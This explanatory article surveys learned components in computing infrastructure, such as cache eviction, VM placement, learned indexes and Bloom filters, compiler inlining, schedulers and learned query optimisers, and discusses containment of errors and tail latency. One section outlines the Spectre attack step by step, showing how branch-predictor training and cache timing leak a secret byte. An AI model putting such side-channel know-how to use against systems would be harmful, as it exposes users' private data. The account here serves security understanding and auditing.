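# Auditing Learned Components Inside Computing Infrastructure

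## What learned components are and which rules they replace

Computing infrastructure is the layer that other programs run on: operating systems, databases, networks, the compilers that turn source code into machine instructions, and the tools engineers use to lay out chips. It makes many small decisions, often in millionths of a second, such as which file to drop from a full memory or which machine should run a job. For most of the history of computing, programmers wrote the rules for these decisions by hand. Over roughly the past decade, researchers and a few large operators have started to replace some of those rules with trained models and, more recently, with code that a language model wrote and an automatic search selected. Such a replacement is a *learned component*. Auditing one means establishing how it reaches its decisions and what happens when they are bad.

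### A full cache

A cache is a small, fast store for copies of data that someone may soon want again. YouTube, for instance, keeps chunks of video in the memory of servers close to its viewers. A request for a chunk that is already in memory is a hit. Any other request is a miss, and the server fetches the chunk from its own disks or, if it isn't there, from a distant origin server. Once the memory is full, the server must also choose what to remove to make room for the new chunk.

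The classic hand-written rule for caches is *least recently used* (LRU), which evicts the item that has gone longest without a request. For items of equal size, the best possible choice is to evict the item whose next request is furthest away, as Belady's MIN algorithm (1966) does. A real cache can't follow MIN because it can't know future requests, but a model can estimate when they will come. *Learning Relaxed Belady for Content Delivery Network Caching* (2020) uses such a model. As described in *HALP* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the model is trained on past requests to predict the time until an item's next one. When space runs out, the cache scores 64 randomly chosen items and evicts the one whose next request is predicted to come latest.

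In this example, a cache with room for three items receives ten requests. Items A and B are popular, and nobody asks for C, D or E more than once.

| Request | LRU | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A | miss | miss |
| 2. B | miss | miss |
| 3. C | miss | miss |
| 4. A | hit | hit |
| 5. D | miss, evicts B | miss, evicts C |
| 6. B | miss, evicts C | hit |
| 7. E | miss, evicts A | miss, evicts D |
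| 8. A | miss, evicts D | hit |
| 9. B | hit | hit |
| 10. A | hit | hit |
| **Hits** | **3** | **5** |

The columns first differ at the fifth request. LRU evicts B, which was last used at the second request, but the next viewer requests B. The learned rule evicts C instead, because its model was fitted to earlier logs in which A and B were requested very often and C rarely. The most hits possible here is five, because each of the five items has to miss once.

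The example favors prediction because the sequence suits the model, which happened to be right every time. LRU does well wherever recent use is a good sign of future use, as Song and colleagues point out. It also has very little overhead.

A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does; each column of the table shows one. A *heuristic* is a short hand-written policy, like LRU, that gives good but not optimal decisions quickly. A *learned component* is a part of a larger computing system, and its decision rule comes from fitting to data or from automated search rather than from a person writing it. The *host system* is the program that contains the learned component and carries out its decisions, in this case the cache. Here the learned component only picks the victim, and ordinary code still does the fetching, storing and deleting.

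### Predictors, trained policies and searched code

The smallest change is to keep the existing algorithm and give it a prediction as an extra input. Google does this with Borg, the program that assigns work to machines across its data centres. Customers rent virtual machines (simulated computers), and Borg has to find a physical host for each. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) explains that Borg first discards every host that lacks room. It then ranks the rest by a list of goals in strict order, using each goal only to break ties left by the goals above it. Tight packing is near the bottom of the list. The learned component estimates how much longer each virtual machine will run, so Borg can favour hosts whose virtual machines should all finish at about the same time, leaving whole hosts empty.

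The model estimates E(*T*ᵣ | *T*ᵤ), the expected remaining running time *T*ᵣ of a virtual machine that has already been up for time *T*ᵤ. In the distribution that Ling and colleagues plot, this expected time rises from 0.2 days when the machine starts to four days after it has run for a day and ten days after it has run for a week. Borg therefore reruns the model as time passes, which lets it recover from a wrong first estimate.

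HALP, the cache eviction rule that Song and colleagues built for YouTube, combines LRU with a small neural network. LRU selects four candidates, and the network compares them in pairs, eliminating one each time, until one remains to be evicted. The server records each pair and which of the two items a viewer requests first, then trains the network on that result.

Reinforcement learning goes further and produces the decision itself. Training uses a reward instead of labelled right answers, and the policy shifts towards actions that earned more reward. *Cold-RL* (Gupta and Bhayani, 2025) applies this to the cache in NGINX, a widely used web server. Its policy, trained on recorded data, looks at a handful of the least recently used objects and reads six features of each, including its size, its age and how long the last fetch from the origin took. It then marks each object yes or no for eviction.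 This policy is harder to audit than Borg's model because its output contains no forecast, such as a predicted lifetime, that anyone with the logs could check.

A learned component can also be code. A language model writes many candidate policies as ordinary programs, a test harness scores each on sample workloads, and the model builds on the better ones in the next round. The program installed in the host system contains no model, and people can read it line by line. *LDOS*, a 2026 SIGOPS post by the Learning Directed Operating System team, cites FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the team's own PolicySmith as searches of this kind, and notes that generated code avoids the overhead of running a model at every decision.

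### Near neighbours

A learned component sits at one fixed point inside a program, where the host system calls it, perhaps thousands of times a second, for one kind of answer. Other things in a data centre are also called AI, such as agents built on language models, which can operate infrastructure from outside. An agent of this sort reads an alert, types commands and reads the output, much as a human administrator would, and it can do whatever its commands permit.

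A chatbot that runs in the data centre is a workload, not a learned component of the infrastructure. A learned component may well have chosen the machine that the chatbot runs on, but the chatbot has no part in that choice.

Parameter tuning is harder to classify. If an engineer runs an automatic search once, finds that a buffer should be 64 megabytes and writes that into a configuration file, the result is a constant in a hand-written rule, not a learned component. *Auto-WLM* (Saxena, Rahman et al., 2023), a paper on Amazon's data warehouse Redshift, makes a similar distinction between tuning the knobs of traditional database parts and embedding a model deep inside the database. *Learning-Augmented Heuristics* (Xia, Nixon et al., 2026) describes a borderline design in which a model periodically chooses the settings of a simple hand-written eviction rule from summary statistics of the traffic.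 The model was trained on 4,140 recorded workloads from production systems. This design is a learned component because the model keeps choosing settings while the cache runs.

### The rules and the case against them

In operating systems, learned components are being tried in place of hand-written rules that determine which task runs next, how much of a file to read in advance, and when to allocate memory in large blocks. In databases, the rules determine how to execute a query and when to start it, while learned indexes predict where to look for a record in a sorted table. Network rules set how fast a sender can transmit without clogging the link (congestion control) and how traffic is spread over the available routes. Compilers use heuristics to decide, for example, when to copy a short function into the code that calls it. Chip designers must decide where to place each block on the silicon,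 and Google's AlphaChip is the best-known attempt to learn this task.

Researchers most often justify replacing fixed rules with learned components by pointing to the variety of applications and hardware. *Toward Reconfigurable Kernel Datapaths with Learned Optimizations* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the kernel, the core of an operating system, must serve some applications that need quick replies and others that need high data throughput. The kernel must also work with devices that differ between vendors and generations. The best way to order requests to a spinning hard disk, for example, is bound to be a poor one for a solid-state drive. A fixed rule reflects its writers' assumptions, which are often unstated.

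The Learning Directed Operating System (LDOS) project makes the fullest version of this case. Its team, from four American universities, notes in the SIGOPS post that Linux still schedules processors with an algorithm proposed in 1995 and by default controls network congestion with one it adopted 20 years ago. The team also cites failures, which are stronger evidence than the algorithms' age. Linux can leave processor cores idle while tasks wait to run, and it can starve a connection of bandwidth. On a consumer robot, a navigation program that ran reliably by itself failed once an object-detection program started beside it, because the operating system began to miss the navigation controller's deadlines. Cloud operators guard against such interference by buying far more hardware than they need, and the team puts utilisation in public clouds as low as 10%.

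The LDOS team traces all this to three faults. First, policies follow rigid logic. Second, they decide in isolation. For example, one part of Linux merges duplicate memory pages without regard to another part that tries to keep pages near the processor that uses them, so the merged page can land in the wrong place. Third, policies are so intertwined with the mechanisms that execute them that useful data stays hidden inside individual subsystems. Only the rigidity is really an argument for learning. The other two faults come from how Linux is built, and a learned policy added to today's kernel would suffer from both, which is why the team wants to design a new system from scratch.

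The same post describes three drawbacks of learned policies. They need a great deal of data, which takes substantial resources to collect on a live system. Running the model takes time, which can cancel out the gain. And unlike a wrong answer from a chatbot, a wrong decision deep in an operating system may go unnoticed until it does serious damage. Qiu and colleagues, who favour learning, also concede that well-tuned heuristics "may already go a long way" on some tasks.

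### What is in production

Nearly all the evidence on deployment comes from three of the largest operators, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, reporting on their own systems. They measure different things and have good reason to publish successes, and a component they quietly switched off would leave little trace. The evidence can therefore show that learned components run at great scale in some places, but not how common they are.

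Song and colleagues reported in 2023 that HALP, a learned cache eviction policy, had been running across YouTube's delivery network since early 2022. It cut the volume of missed data at peak hours by 9.1% on average and used 1.8% more processor time. (They estimated that the 64-item method would use about 19% more, too much to deploy.) Yet Xia and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that production caches "overwhelmingly rely on static heuristics" and that operators have adopted very few of the smarter designs, "if any". HALP contradicts the "if any", at least as of 2023, but not the rest. Learned eviction most likely remains rare outside one company that serves an unusual amount of video.

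*Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) reports that Google has used predictions of virtual machine lifetimes in Borg since early 2024, and that the share of empty hosts rose by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points. One point is typically equivalent to about 1% of a cluster's capacity. Google compiles the model into Borg, where a prediction takes a median of nine microseconds. The paper distinguishes this algorithm, NILAS, from two more ambitious ones in the same family, for which it gives only simulation results. The earlier LAVA paper, which Worah and Maas also co-wrote, described the whole approach more loosely as running in production.

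Microsoft's Azure cloud also uses lifetime predictions. *Virtual Machine Allocation with Lifetime Predictions*, a 2023 paper, reports that a "robust version" of its algorithms had gone into production and achieved the gains expected from simulations. Ling and colleagues add that the deployed version uses the prediction only to adjust how coarsely the old packing rule scores hosts, which makes the gain smaller but the system more tolerant of mistakes.

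Cloud providers sell more processor cores than they have and must decide how many more. In May 2025, Azure still used a heuristic for this. *ProtoRAIL* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2025) reports that the heuristic compared expected use with a threshold and then applied one constant rate to all of a client's machines. In a replay of two weeks of recorded use, the paper's learned agent saved 20.5% of core hours, compared with 5.2% for the heuristic. The agent was being piloted on Microsoft's own workloads, with full deployment planned. *Coach* (Reidys, Zardoshti and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to memory and other resources by pairing virtual machines that peak at different times of day. It reports room for up to about 26% more virtual machines in experiments with production traces.

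Amazon's data warehouse, Redshift, schedules customers' queries with a learned component called Auto-WLM. It predicts each query's running time and memory needs, then uses the prediction to set the query's priority and decide whether it should start at once, wait, or go to an extra cluster. By 2023 Auto-WLM scheduled every query on Redshift, making millions of decisions a day. Its designers believed it was the first such component in a customer-facing data warehouse. The earlier successes they knew of, such as a learned index in Google's Bigtable and query steering in Microsoft's SCOPE, served internal workloads. *Stage* (Wu, Kraska and colleagues, 2024) confirms that Redshift still used predicted running times for admission and scheduling a year later.

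A newer Redshift feature also predicts how much computing power a customer will need and adds it before queries start to queue. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Redshift Serverless with AI-driven scaling and optimization* (2024) reported up to ten times better price-performance on variable workloads, a best-case figure from the company's internal tests. AWS's *Amazon Redshift Serverless AI-driven scaling is now the default for new workgroups* (2026) says the feature has been on by default since April 2026 but gives no performance figures. The default may matter more than the missing figures, because new customers now get the learned component without choosing it.

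Kernels have been slower to adopt learned components. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists research prototypes that beat the standard rules on average at reading files ahead, predicting storage device delays and controlling congestion. It also reports that kernel maintainers are reluctant to use them, partly because it is hard to explain why a model made a given decision or to reproduce the conditions in which it did. The LDOS project has a five-year, $12 million grant, according to UT Austin, its lead university. LDOS's *Approach* gives the project's target date as "the 2030s and beyond".

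## When a wrong prediction costs only time

Kernel maintainers hesitate over policies whose decisions nobody can explain. The usual reply is that an explanation matters little if a bad decision can at worst waste time. This reply assumes that the component chooses only among correct options, that a bad choice therefore slows the system but never produces a wrong result, and that operators can tolerate and will notice the slowdown. If all three assumptions hold, an auditor can largely ignore the model and read the ordinary code around it.

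### Options that are all correct

A database that keeps its records sorted by key needs a quick way to find the position of any key. Databases traditionally use a B-tree, in which each level narrows the search to a smaller stretch of the table. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a B-tree is already a kind of model, since it takes a key and returns an approximate position. They replaced it with small trained models. The predicted position is *F*(key) × *N*, where *N* is the number of records and *F*(key) is the model's estimate of the share of records whose keys are no higher than the one sought.

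The model's prediction of a record's position is usually a little off, but the table is sorted, so a short search nearby finds the record. To limit that search, the database runs the finished model once on every stored key and saves the largest error.

Suppose the table has 1,000,000 keys and the largest error is 128 positions. The record must lie within 128 positions of the prediction, a window of 257 positions. Binary search, which halves the window with each comparison, needs at most 9 comparisons there, against 20 for the whole table. Now suppose the keys follow no pattern the model can capture, and the largest error is 100,000. The window grows to 200,001 positions and the search takes up to 18 comparisons. Running the model may well take longer than the two comparisons it saves, but the database still finds the right record.

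On three sets of about 200 million numeric keys, Kraska and colleagues' index was up to three times as fast as a well-tuned B-tree and up to a hundred times smaller. On text keys most of the speed advantage disappeared. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) also found that learned indexes were faster on four real datasets when the tables were held in memory and didn't change.

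A wrong prediction can still produce a wrong answer when the search is for a key that isn't in the table, because the database measured the error only on keys that are. For example, a request for all log entries since 10:00 has to find the first entry at or after 10:00, even if no entry has that exact time. If the model's predictions always rise with the key, the prediction for 10:00 falls between those for the neighbouring keys, and the error limit still holds. A neural network's predictions may not always rise with the key, so its prediction for a missing key can be far off. The search then stops at the edge of the wrong window and returns the wrong starting point, and the user would get an incomplete list of log entries with no error message.

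Kraska and colleagues describe the problem and offer several remedies. One is to widen the window whenever the search ends at its edge. This works because a sorted table lets the database check an answer cheaply: the entry it found must be at or after 10:00 and the one before it must be earlier. New records need similar care, since they shift the positions of old ones and make the recorded error out of date. (Someone who can insert chosen keys can also make the errors large on purpose.)

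A Bloom filter has a simpler task, checking whether a key is in a set. Databases use one to avoid unnecessary disk reads. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Adding a key sets several bits to 1, at positions computed from the key by scrambling functions called hashes. To look up a key, the database checks the same positions. If any of them holds a 0, the key is absent. If all are 1, the key is probably present, though other keys may have set those bits. The filter can therefore produce false positives but never false negatives. A false positive wastes one disk read, whereas a false negative would make the database report an existing record as missing.

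A trained classifier produces false negatives as well as false positives, so a learned Bloom filter needs a backup. The model scores each query, and if the score reaches a threshold, the database answers yes. Otherwise it checks a small ordinary Bloom filter containing every stored key that the model scored below the threshold, so every stored key gets a yes. Kraska and colleagues tested this on 1.7 million addresses of phishing sites. Their neural network missed 55% of the addresses, far too many for a detector used by itself, but with the backup the structure missed none. It took up 1.31 megabytes, 36% less than an ordinary filter with the same target of 1% false positives.

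The limit on false positives is weaker than it looks. Mitzenmacher (2018), in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures*, shows that an ordinary filter has nearly the same false positive rate for any queries chosen without knowledge of its hashes. For a learned filter the rate is

α + (1 − α)β,

where α is the share of queries for absent keys that the model wrongly accepts and β is the backup filter's own false positive rate. The builder can fix β, but α depends on what people ask. In Mitzenmacher's example the possible keys are the numbers below 1,000,000. The set contains half of the numbers between 1,000 and 2,000, plus 500 scattered elsewhere, and the model accepts everything in the crowded stretch. With queries spread evenly over the whole range, the paper gives a false positive rate of 0.04%. If the queries all come from the lowest 100,000 numbers, the rate rises to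 0.22%, although neither the model nor the set has changed. (The setup really implies rates two and a half times higher in both cases, but the increase is the same.)

Whether a false positive only wastes time also depends on the host system. In a database, it causes a disk read that finds nothing. A browser that blocked every address its phishing filter flagged would block some legitimate sites, so it would have to check each flagged address against the full list first.

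Compilers fit the first premise best. Inlining copies a function's code into the place that calls it. This removes the work of making the call and often lets the compiler simplify the copy, but it can also make the program bigger. The program computes the same results whether or not a call is inlined. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced the inlining rule in LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler. The old rule estimated the overhead of each copy and compared it with a threshold that engineers had tuned for years. The new one is a small neural network that returns 1 to inline a call or 0 to leave it alone. Its training reward is the number of bytes saved, including those of the original function if no calls to it remain and the compiler can delete it. Programs were up to 7% smaller than with LLVM's own setting for minimum size.

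Trofin and colleagues state their principle as "we replace heuristics, not semantics-preserving code". The network decides whether to inline a function call, and the existing code still does the inlining. They froze the network before building it into the compiler, so the same source code always compiles to the same program, and an engineer can switch a troublesome file back to the old heuristic. They also gave up on making the policy readable, a choice that would be much harder to defend if a program's meaning depended on the policy. The inlining code itself could still have a bug, and a new policy may call that code in combinations that the old one rarely produced, so the compiler's ordinary tests still matter.

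### Guesses that leave traces

Processors have contained an adaptive predictor for decades. When a program reaches an "if", the value that decides which way to go may take several hundred clock cycles to arrive from memory. Meanwhile, the processor predicts the outcome from what happened before, saves a checkpoint and continues on that prediction. It keeps the work if the prediction was right and otherwise returns to the checkpoint, having lost some time.

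A common, simple branch predictor keeps a two-bit counter for each branch and reverses a firm prediction only after two wrong predictions in a row. In 2001, Jiménez and Lin's *Neural Methods for Dynamic Branch Prediction* replaced the counters with perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. Samsung later built perceptron predictors, which are fully learned components, into its Exynos processor cores (Grayson, Rupley and colleagues, 2020).

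Branch prediction looks like an ideal case for the containment argument, since the processor checks every guess and undoes the wrong ones. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, note that for this reason people had assumed the errors had no security implications. Their attack exploits a common piece of code, which checks that a number *x* is within the length of a list, reads item *x*, and uses that item to choose an entry in a second table. It works like this:

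1. The attacker runs the code repeatedly with valid values of *x*, until the processor predicts that the check will pass.
2. The attacker removes the list's length from the processor's cache, so that the next check will be slow, and supplies an *x* that points beyond the list to a secret byte.
3. The processor predicts that the check will pass and reads the secret, say 83. It then reads entry 83 of the second table, which puts that entry in the cache.
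4. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards its results, but entry 83 stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read of each of the table's 256 entries. Entry 83 comes back fastest, which gives away the secret.

The program never produced a wrong result, and its registers and memory ended up exactly as they would have with a perfect predictor. But the designers had left the cache out of the rollback because it was supposed to affect only speed, and an attacker can measure speed. The second premise, that a bad choice slows a program without making its results wrong, was true of the program's output, but an attacker could still learn the secret.

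In another version of the attack, the attacker trains the predictor from a separate program. Programs on the same processor can share the predictor's records, so the attacker's training can determine how the processor predicts a branch in the victim's program. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated Spectre on Intel, AMD and ARM-based processors, and read a browser's memory with ordinary JavaScript.

Manufacturers responded by separating predictions made for different programs and privilege levels, but eight years later the repairs are still incomplete. *Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, 2025) showed that the predictor's delayed updates can break this separation. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) describes an attack that uses predictions left over from code that no longer exists. The attack read protected memory on current Intel processors despite all the enabled defences,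 and Linux has since added a new defence. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026), researchers have also found the main Spectre variants on processors with a newer, open design.

A learned component in a shared cache or scheduler can remember one customer's behaviour and affect another's waiting time, which can leak information about the first customer to the second. An ordinary LRU cache can leak in the same way, but a component that keeps more history has more to leak. A proof that the component never changes a result does not rule out such a leak.

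### Options that were never all correct

Some components can choose an action that isn't allowed. Saxena and colleagues give two examples in their paper on learned policies in operating systems. A policy that reads files ahead of time could load more than a process's memory limit permits. A scheduler could assign a thread (one strand of a running program) to a processor node that doesn't exist. Large servers group their processors into nodes, each with its own nearby memory, and the number of nodes varies from server to server. A model trained on four-node machines might well return "node 3" on a machine that has only nodes 0 and 1.

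The simplest remedy is to remove the illegal options before using the model's prediction. Google's Borg does this when it places virtual machines. A bad lifetime prediction can waste capacity, but it can't put a virtual machine on a host that Borg has already ruled out for lack of room. The first premise holds because of this filter, so the filter is the part to audit.

No filter can do this when the correct options aren't known in advance. Microsoft has experimented with selling more memory than a server has, which relies on customers' memory use peaking at different times of day. If the model underestimates those peaks, the server runs short of memory that customers have paid for. No one can tell whether the allocation was acceptable until that afternoon.

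### Lost time that nobody can tolerate

The third premise fails most clearly where there are deadlines. The LDOS team's SIGOPS post describes a robot whose navigation failed once a second program was running, even though the hardware was ample for both. Its ordinary hand-written scheduler always gave the processor to a program that was ready to run, so each decision was valid on its own. But a navigation controller has to keep correcting the robot's course, and together these decisions delayed the corrections enough to cause a crash or a missed turn. A robot moving at one metre per second that waits half a second for its next correction travels 50 centimetres on an outdated command.

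This case shows that a scheduler, learned or not, can cause a failure without ever returning an incorrect answer. It is not evidence against learned schedulers.

Timeouts turn delays into failures in ordinary data centres too. If a client times out after one second, a server that takes 1.1 seconds has done the work for nothing. Clients usually retry, so an overloaded server then gets even more requests.

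Starvation, where a task waits without limit, is harder to spot. Take a scheduler that always runs the task with the shortest predicted time, on a processor that receives a new 10-millisecond task every 10 milliseconds. If the model wrongly predicts that one small task will take a second, the scheduler always has a shorter task to run first, and the small task never runs. The processor stays fully busy and every finished task waited only briefly, so the usual averages look excellent. Saxena and colleagues therefore suggest checking for starvation directly, for instance with a rule that no ready task may wait more than 100 milliseconds.

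Operators may not notice ordinary slowness either, because they can't see how the system would have performed with different predictions. A cache's logs show a hit rate of 94%, but not the 95% that another policy would have achieved. Some inefficiencies are easier to detect than others. Trofin and colleagues chose program size over speed for their first attempt partly because size is easy to measure and doesn't vary from run to run.

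Hand-written rules have these faults too. Saxena and colleagues note that current kernels can take hundreds of milliseconds to supply a page of memory, yet people hold learned policies to a stricter standard, as they do driverless cars. The stricter standard is partly justified, because after decades of use engineers know roughly where the old rules fail, and a new model may fail in different places.

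### Where the error stops

An error is contained by design if every answer the component can give is acceptable, so the host system doesn't need to check the answer. It is contained by a later check if the component can be wrong but the host tests or repairs its answer before anything depends on it. Otherwise it is not contained. Each label applies to one kind of harm, so a component can have different labels for different harms.

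| Component and possible harm | What stops the error | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Learned inlining changes a program's results | Both choices preserve the program's meaning | By design |
| Lifetime prediction overfills a host | Borg ranks only hosts with room | By design |
| Learned index returns the wrong record | Search of the sorted table, widened at the edges | By a later check |
| Learned Bloom filter reports a missing record as present | The disk read finds nothing | By a later check |
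| Branch predictor changes a program's results | The processor returns to its checkpoint | By a later check |
| Branch predictor exposes a secret | Nothing in the original designs | Not contained |
| Scheduler makes a robot miss a deadline | Nothing, unless the host enforces deadlines | Not contained |

For inlining, the auditor has to confirm that the network can return only 0 or 1 and that the inlining code is sound. Neither check depends on how good the network is. For the learned index, the auditor has to test the search, especially with missing and newly added keys. In the robot's scheduler, no other code prevents a late decision from affecting the wheels, so the auditor has to find out how badly the policy itself can behave.

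## Good averages and bad worst cases

Designers usually report a learned policy's average performance, which can improve while the worst cases get much worse. Suppose a storage server answers 1,000 requests, ten of which are awkward.

| | Old rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| 990 ordinary requests | 100 ms each | 60 ms each |
| 10 awkward requests | 300 ms each | 3,000 ms each |
| **Mean** | **102 ms** | **89.4 ms** |

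The mean falls by 12%, but *tail latency*, the delay for the slowest requests (here the slowest 1%), increases tenfold. Training that minimises mean time would still select the learned rule, because it saves 39,600 ms on the ordinary requests and adds only 27,000 ms on the awkward ones. Rare requests also provide few training examples, so the rule is more likely to make errors on them.

Users may notice slow requests more than the average response time. If a web page needs 100 such requests and must wait for the slowest, the chance that at least one is awkward is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The average page then takes 1.9 seconds under the learned rule and 0.23 seconds under the old one.

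The mix of requests can also change. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a component was trained or tuned on and those it receives in use. If awkward requests rise from 1% to 5% of the total, the mean is 207 ms under the learned rule and 110 ms under the old one. The learned rule has the lower mean only while awkward requests make up less than about 1.5% of the total.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *NeurBench*, distinguish shifts in a database's contents from shifts in the queries people send. They measure both with a drift factor

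*d* = *D*(P, P′) / log 2,

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The factor is 0 if the old distribution P and the new one P′ are identical, and 1 if they have nothing in common. For the change from 1% to 5% awkward requests it is only about 0.01, although that change makes the learned rule nearly twice as slow as the old one. The harm depends less on the size of a shift than on whether it brings more of the requests that the policy handles badly.

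### How a database chooses a plan

The best evidence on these problems comes from databases. A query often has to combine several tables, such as films, their casts and their production companies. Matching the rows of two tables is called a join. The database's *query optimiser* chooses the order and method for joining the tables. Every valid plan returns the same rows, but some plans take much longer than others. In *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?*, Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues (2025) ran all 120 possible join orders for one query on four tables. The fastest took 2.2 seconds and the slowest took 11.2.

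A traditional optimiser estimates how many rows each step will produce (the step's *cardinality*), uses these row counts to estimate how much work each candidate plan would take, and picks the plan with the least work. The row counts are the least reliable part of this process. Suppose a table lists a million films, of which 5% were made in Japan and 5% are in Japanese. If the optimiser treats the two conditions as independent, it expects 0.25% of the films, or 2,500, to meet both. But most films in Japanese are made in Japan, so the true number might be 48,000.

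Now the query needs the cast of each of these films. A *loop join* looks up each film's cast separately, which is quick for a few films. A *hash join* reads the whole cast table once. If one lookup takes 0.1 ms and reading the table takes two seconds, the loop join appears to need a quarter of a second, so the optimiser chooses it. The loop join actually takes 4.8 seconds.

A wrong count can also put the joins in the wrong order, since it is usually faster to start with the joins that leave few rows. Trying every order soon becomes impractical as the number of tables grows, and PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, stops searching exhaustively once a query has 12 tables.

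### Learned row counts

A learned estimator can pick up the link between country and language. Some learned estimators train on past queries and their true row counts. Others learn how the values in a table's columns occur together. *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2020) compared five learned estimators with nine traditional methods on four real tables, using 10,000 test queries per table. Each estimate's score was its *q-error*, the larger of the estimated and true counts divided by the smaller. A perfect estimate scores 1, and the estimate of 2,500 films in the example scores 19.

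The learned methods were more accurate in almost every comparison. These are some of the q-errors on the largest table, which had 11.6 million rows:

| Estimator | Median | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 1.19 | 3,255 | about 100,000 |
| Random sample of 1.5% of the rows | 1.01 | 19 | 231 |
| LW-XGB (learned from queries) | 1.00 | 6.2 | about 30,000 |
| DeepDB (learned from the table) | 1.02 | 5.9 | 5,086 |
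| Naru (learned from the table) | 1.01 | 1.35 | 16 |

LW-XGB beat the random sample at both the median and the 99th percentile, but its worst error was about 130 times larger. Learning doesn't always lead to large worst-case errors. Naru, also a learned estimator, had the smallest worst error of all, and PostgreSQL's traditional estimates had a larger one than any learned method in the table. The median errors of the three learned estimators were within 2% of one another, so you could not tell from the medians which estimator was off by a factor of 16 at worst and which by 30,000.

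Naru was accurate, but training it on this table took more than four hours on a graphics processor, whereas the ordinary databases collected their statistics in seconds. If the table changes, the outdated model stays in use until its replacement is ready. To test the effect of such changes, Wang and colleagues added 20% new rows in which the columns were related differently. With 50 minutes allowed for the update on the largest table, a commercial database's error at the 99th percentile was about 100 times smaller than DeepDB's. DeepDB had updated in time, but its quick update missed the changed relationships. The test was harsh because the new rows had the strongest correlations the data allowed.

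Some estimates were also inconsistent. Narrowing a condition from the range 320–800 to 340–740 raised LW-XGB's estimate by 60.8%, although a narrower range can't match more rows. Naru uses random sampling to compute its estimates, and over 2,000 runs of one query with a true count of 1,036, they ranged from 0 to 5,992. An engineer trying to reproduce a customer's slow query might therefore get a different plan each time.

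These results are from 2020, and newer work assumes that models will become outdated and tries to manage the problem. In *SWatcher+*, Liu, Capol and colleagues (2026) first tried tracking the true row counts for a sample of queries and retraining when the errors grew. This added 116 seconds of overhead and saved 66 seconds of query time. Their full system tracks only the counts that affect the choice of plan, and it corrects the old model's estimates at once instead of waiting for retraining. With one widely studied estimator, it beat retraining at fixed intervals on 14 of 16 types of query, even when the researchers chose the best interval with hindsight.

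Liu and colleagues also confirmed that correcting only some of the errors can make a plan worse. Suppose two inputs have 1,000 and 5,000 rows, and the model estimates 100 and 500. Both estimates are ten times too low, but the optimiser still starts with the smaller input. If a correction raises only the first estimate to 1,000, the optimiser starts with the larger input.

### Steering the old optimiser

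Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2020) acknowledged in *Bao* that earlier learned optimisers, including some of their own, could beat traditional ones on average and still run a few queries 100 times slower. Bao is more cautious. It leaves the planning to the database's existing optimiser and chooses only a set of hints, which are switches that rule out certain methods. It chooses them for each query because no fixed setting suits every query. Switching off loop joins in PostgreSQL, for example, made one test query three times as fast and another almost 50 times slower.

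Bao handles a query as follows:

1. The optimiser produces one plan for each set of hints. (*Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (2022) puts the number of sets at 48.)
2. A neural network predicts how long each plan will take.
3. The database runs the plan with the shortest predicted time.
4. Bao records the actual time and periodically retrains the network on these records.

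If Bao always ran the plan it predicted to be fastest, it would never collect data on plans it had wrongly predicted to be slow. So at each retraining it uses Thompson sampling, which draws a network at random from those that fit the records reasonably well. The network drawn sometimes favours an untried plan. Bao learns from the result, but if the plan is slow, a user has to wait for it.

Marcus and colleagues reported that Bao needed about an hour of training and, after a few hours, greatly improved tail latency as well as average latency. Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger (2023), in *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?*, retested Bao and four other learned optimisers under uniform conditions. Their main benchmark has 113 queries on a film database, many of them near-copies of one another. The easiest test held back one query from each group of near-copies and trained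 on the rest, while the hardest held back whole groups. They included the time spent choosing each plan in the total, along with the time spent running it.

Even on the easiest test, Bao took 25% longer than PostgreSQL, Neo 286% longer and Balsa 411% longer. Bao's plans ran about as fast as PostgreSQL's, at around 30 seconds for the whole test set, but it needed 8.5 seconds more to choose them. LEON spent 9.6 hours choosing its plans. HybridQO did best and clearly beat PostgreSQL in a few of the tests. Bao was at some disadvantage because it trained on roughly 100 queries or fewer, while its designers had used 2,500.

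Lehmann and colleagues also tested a shift in the data. They deleted half the films, trained Bao on the smaller database and compared it with a version trained on the full one. One query took 0.35 seconds with the version trained on the full database and 8.4 seconds with the other. Another query hit the time limit under one of the four models trained on half the data and took 19 seconds longer under the other three. A few queries sped up, by a factor of 1.9 at most. PostgreSQL also had bad cases. When the researchers switched off two of its methods for reading tables, one query ran 5.5 times faster.

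Real databases rarely double in size overnight. On data from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (2025) found that the best hints had changed for 1% of queries after a month, 10% after a year and 21% after two years. Even a large shift in the data need not seriously harm performance. *LQRS* (2025) describes a learned optimiser for Spark SQL, which runs queries on clusters of machines. Trained only on films released by 1950, less than a tenth of the data, it beat Spark's own optimiser on the full database in one of two tests and did slightly worse in the other. But a change in the execution environment slowed it more than it slowed Lero, the other learned optimiser in the comparison.

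### More accurate predictions, worse plans

Heinrich and colleagues tested a different part of the optimiser, the cost model, which predicts how long a plan will take. On a film database, all seven learned cost models had a smaller median error than PostgreSQL's. They then used each model to pick the join orders for 70 queries. The best possible orders took 446 seconds in total, PostgreSQL's took 518, the best learned model's took 530, and the worst learned model's took 830.

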